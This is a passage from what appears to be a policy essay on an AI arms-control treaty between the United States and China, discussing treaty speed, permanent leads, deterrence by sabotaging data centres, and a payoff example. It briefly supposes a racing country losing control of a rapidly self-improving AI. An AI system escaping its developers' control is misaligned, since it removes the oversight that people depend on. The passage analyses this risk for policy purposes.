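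Technology also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. UN experts took 11 years to produce the voluntary cyber norms, so non-binding rules are not always fast, although supporters of a regime complex say they are quicker to revise. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule suggests that a treaty can keep up if its parties agree in advance to let a majority adjust the technical limits. For an AI treaty to work this way, the United States and China would have to accept that other countries might outvote them. If they insisted on a veto, the treaty would lose much of its speed.

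### A lead that rivals could not reverse

The last difference is that a lead in AI might be permanent, which would remove the threat of retaliation that most arms control depends on. So far leads have been short. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Hatz also cites Ord, who found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak too. But a seven-month lead might still become permanent if an AI system could improve itself quickly enough.

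Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals could deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the data centres involved. Such threats could make verification harder. Iran restricted inspectors' access after the attacks on its nuclear sites, and a country that expected attacks on its data centres would have a strong reason to hide them.

A permanent lead would also be worth less if the race to get it might end in disaster. In the earlier example, each of two rivals got 3 per period if both held back, and a cheater got 5. Suppose the cheater now keeps that 5 for ever, but has a chance p of losing control of its AI, after which it gets 0. Holding back is at least as good when

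3 ≥ 5 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be at least 0.4. If the disaster counts as −10 in every period instead of 0, p needs to be only about 0.13.

Martin and Kelly's claim that restraint is rational thus depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks the race is and whether it expects the other to hold back. A government that put the chance of disaster at 5% would race in both versions of the example. Shared evidence about accidents might change that estimate, so the easiest of the tasks could affect the hardest. No agreement currently requires the American and Chinese governments to exchange incident reports, and officials who read the same reports might still disagree about the danger.
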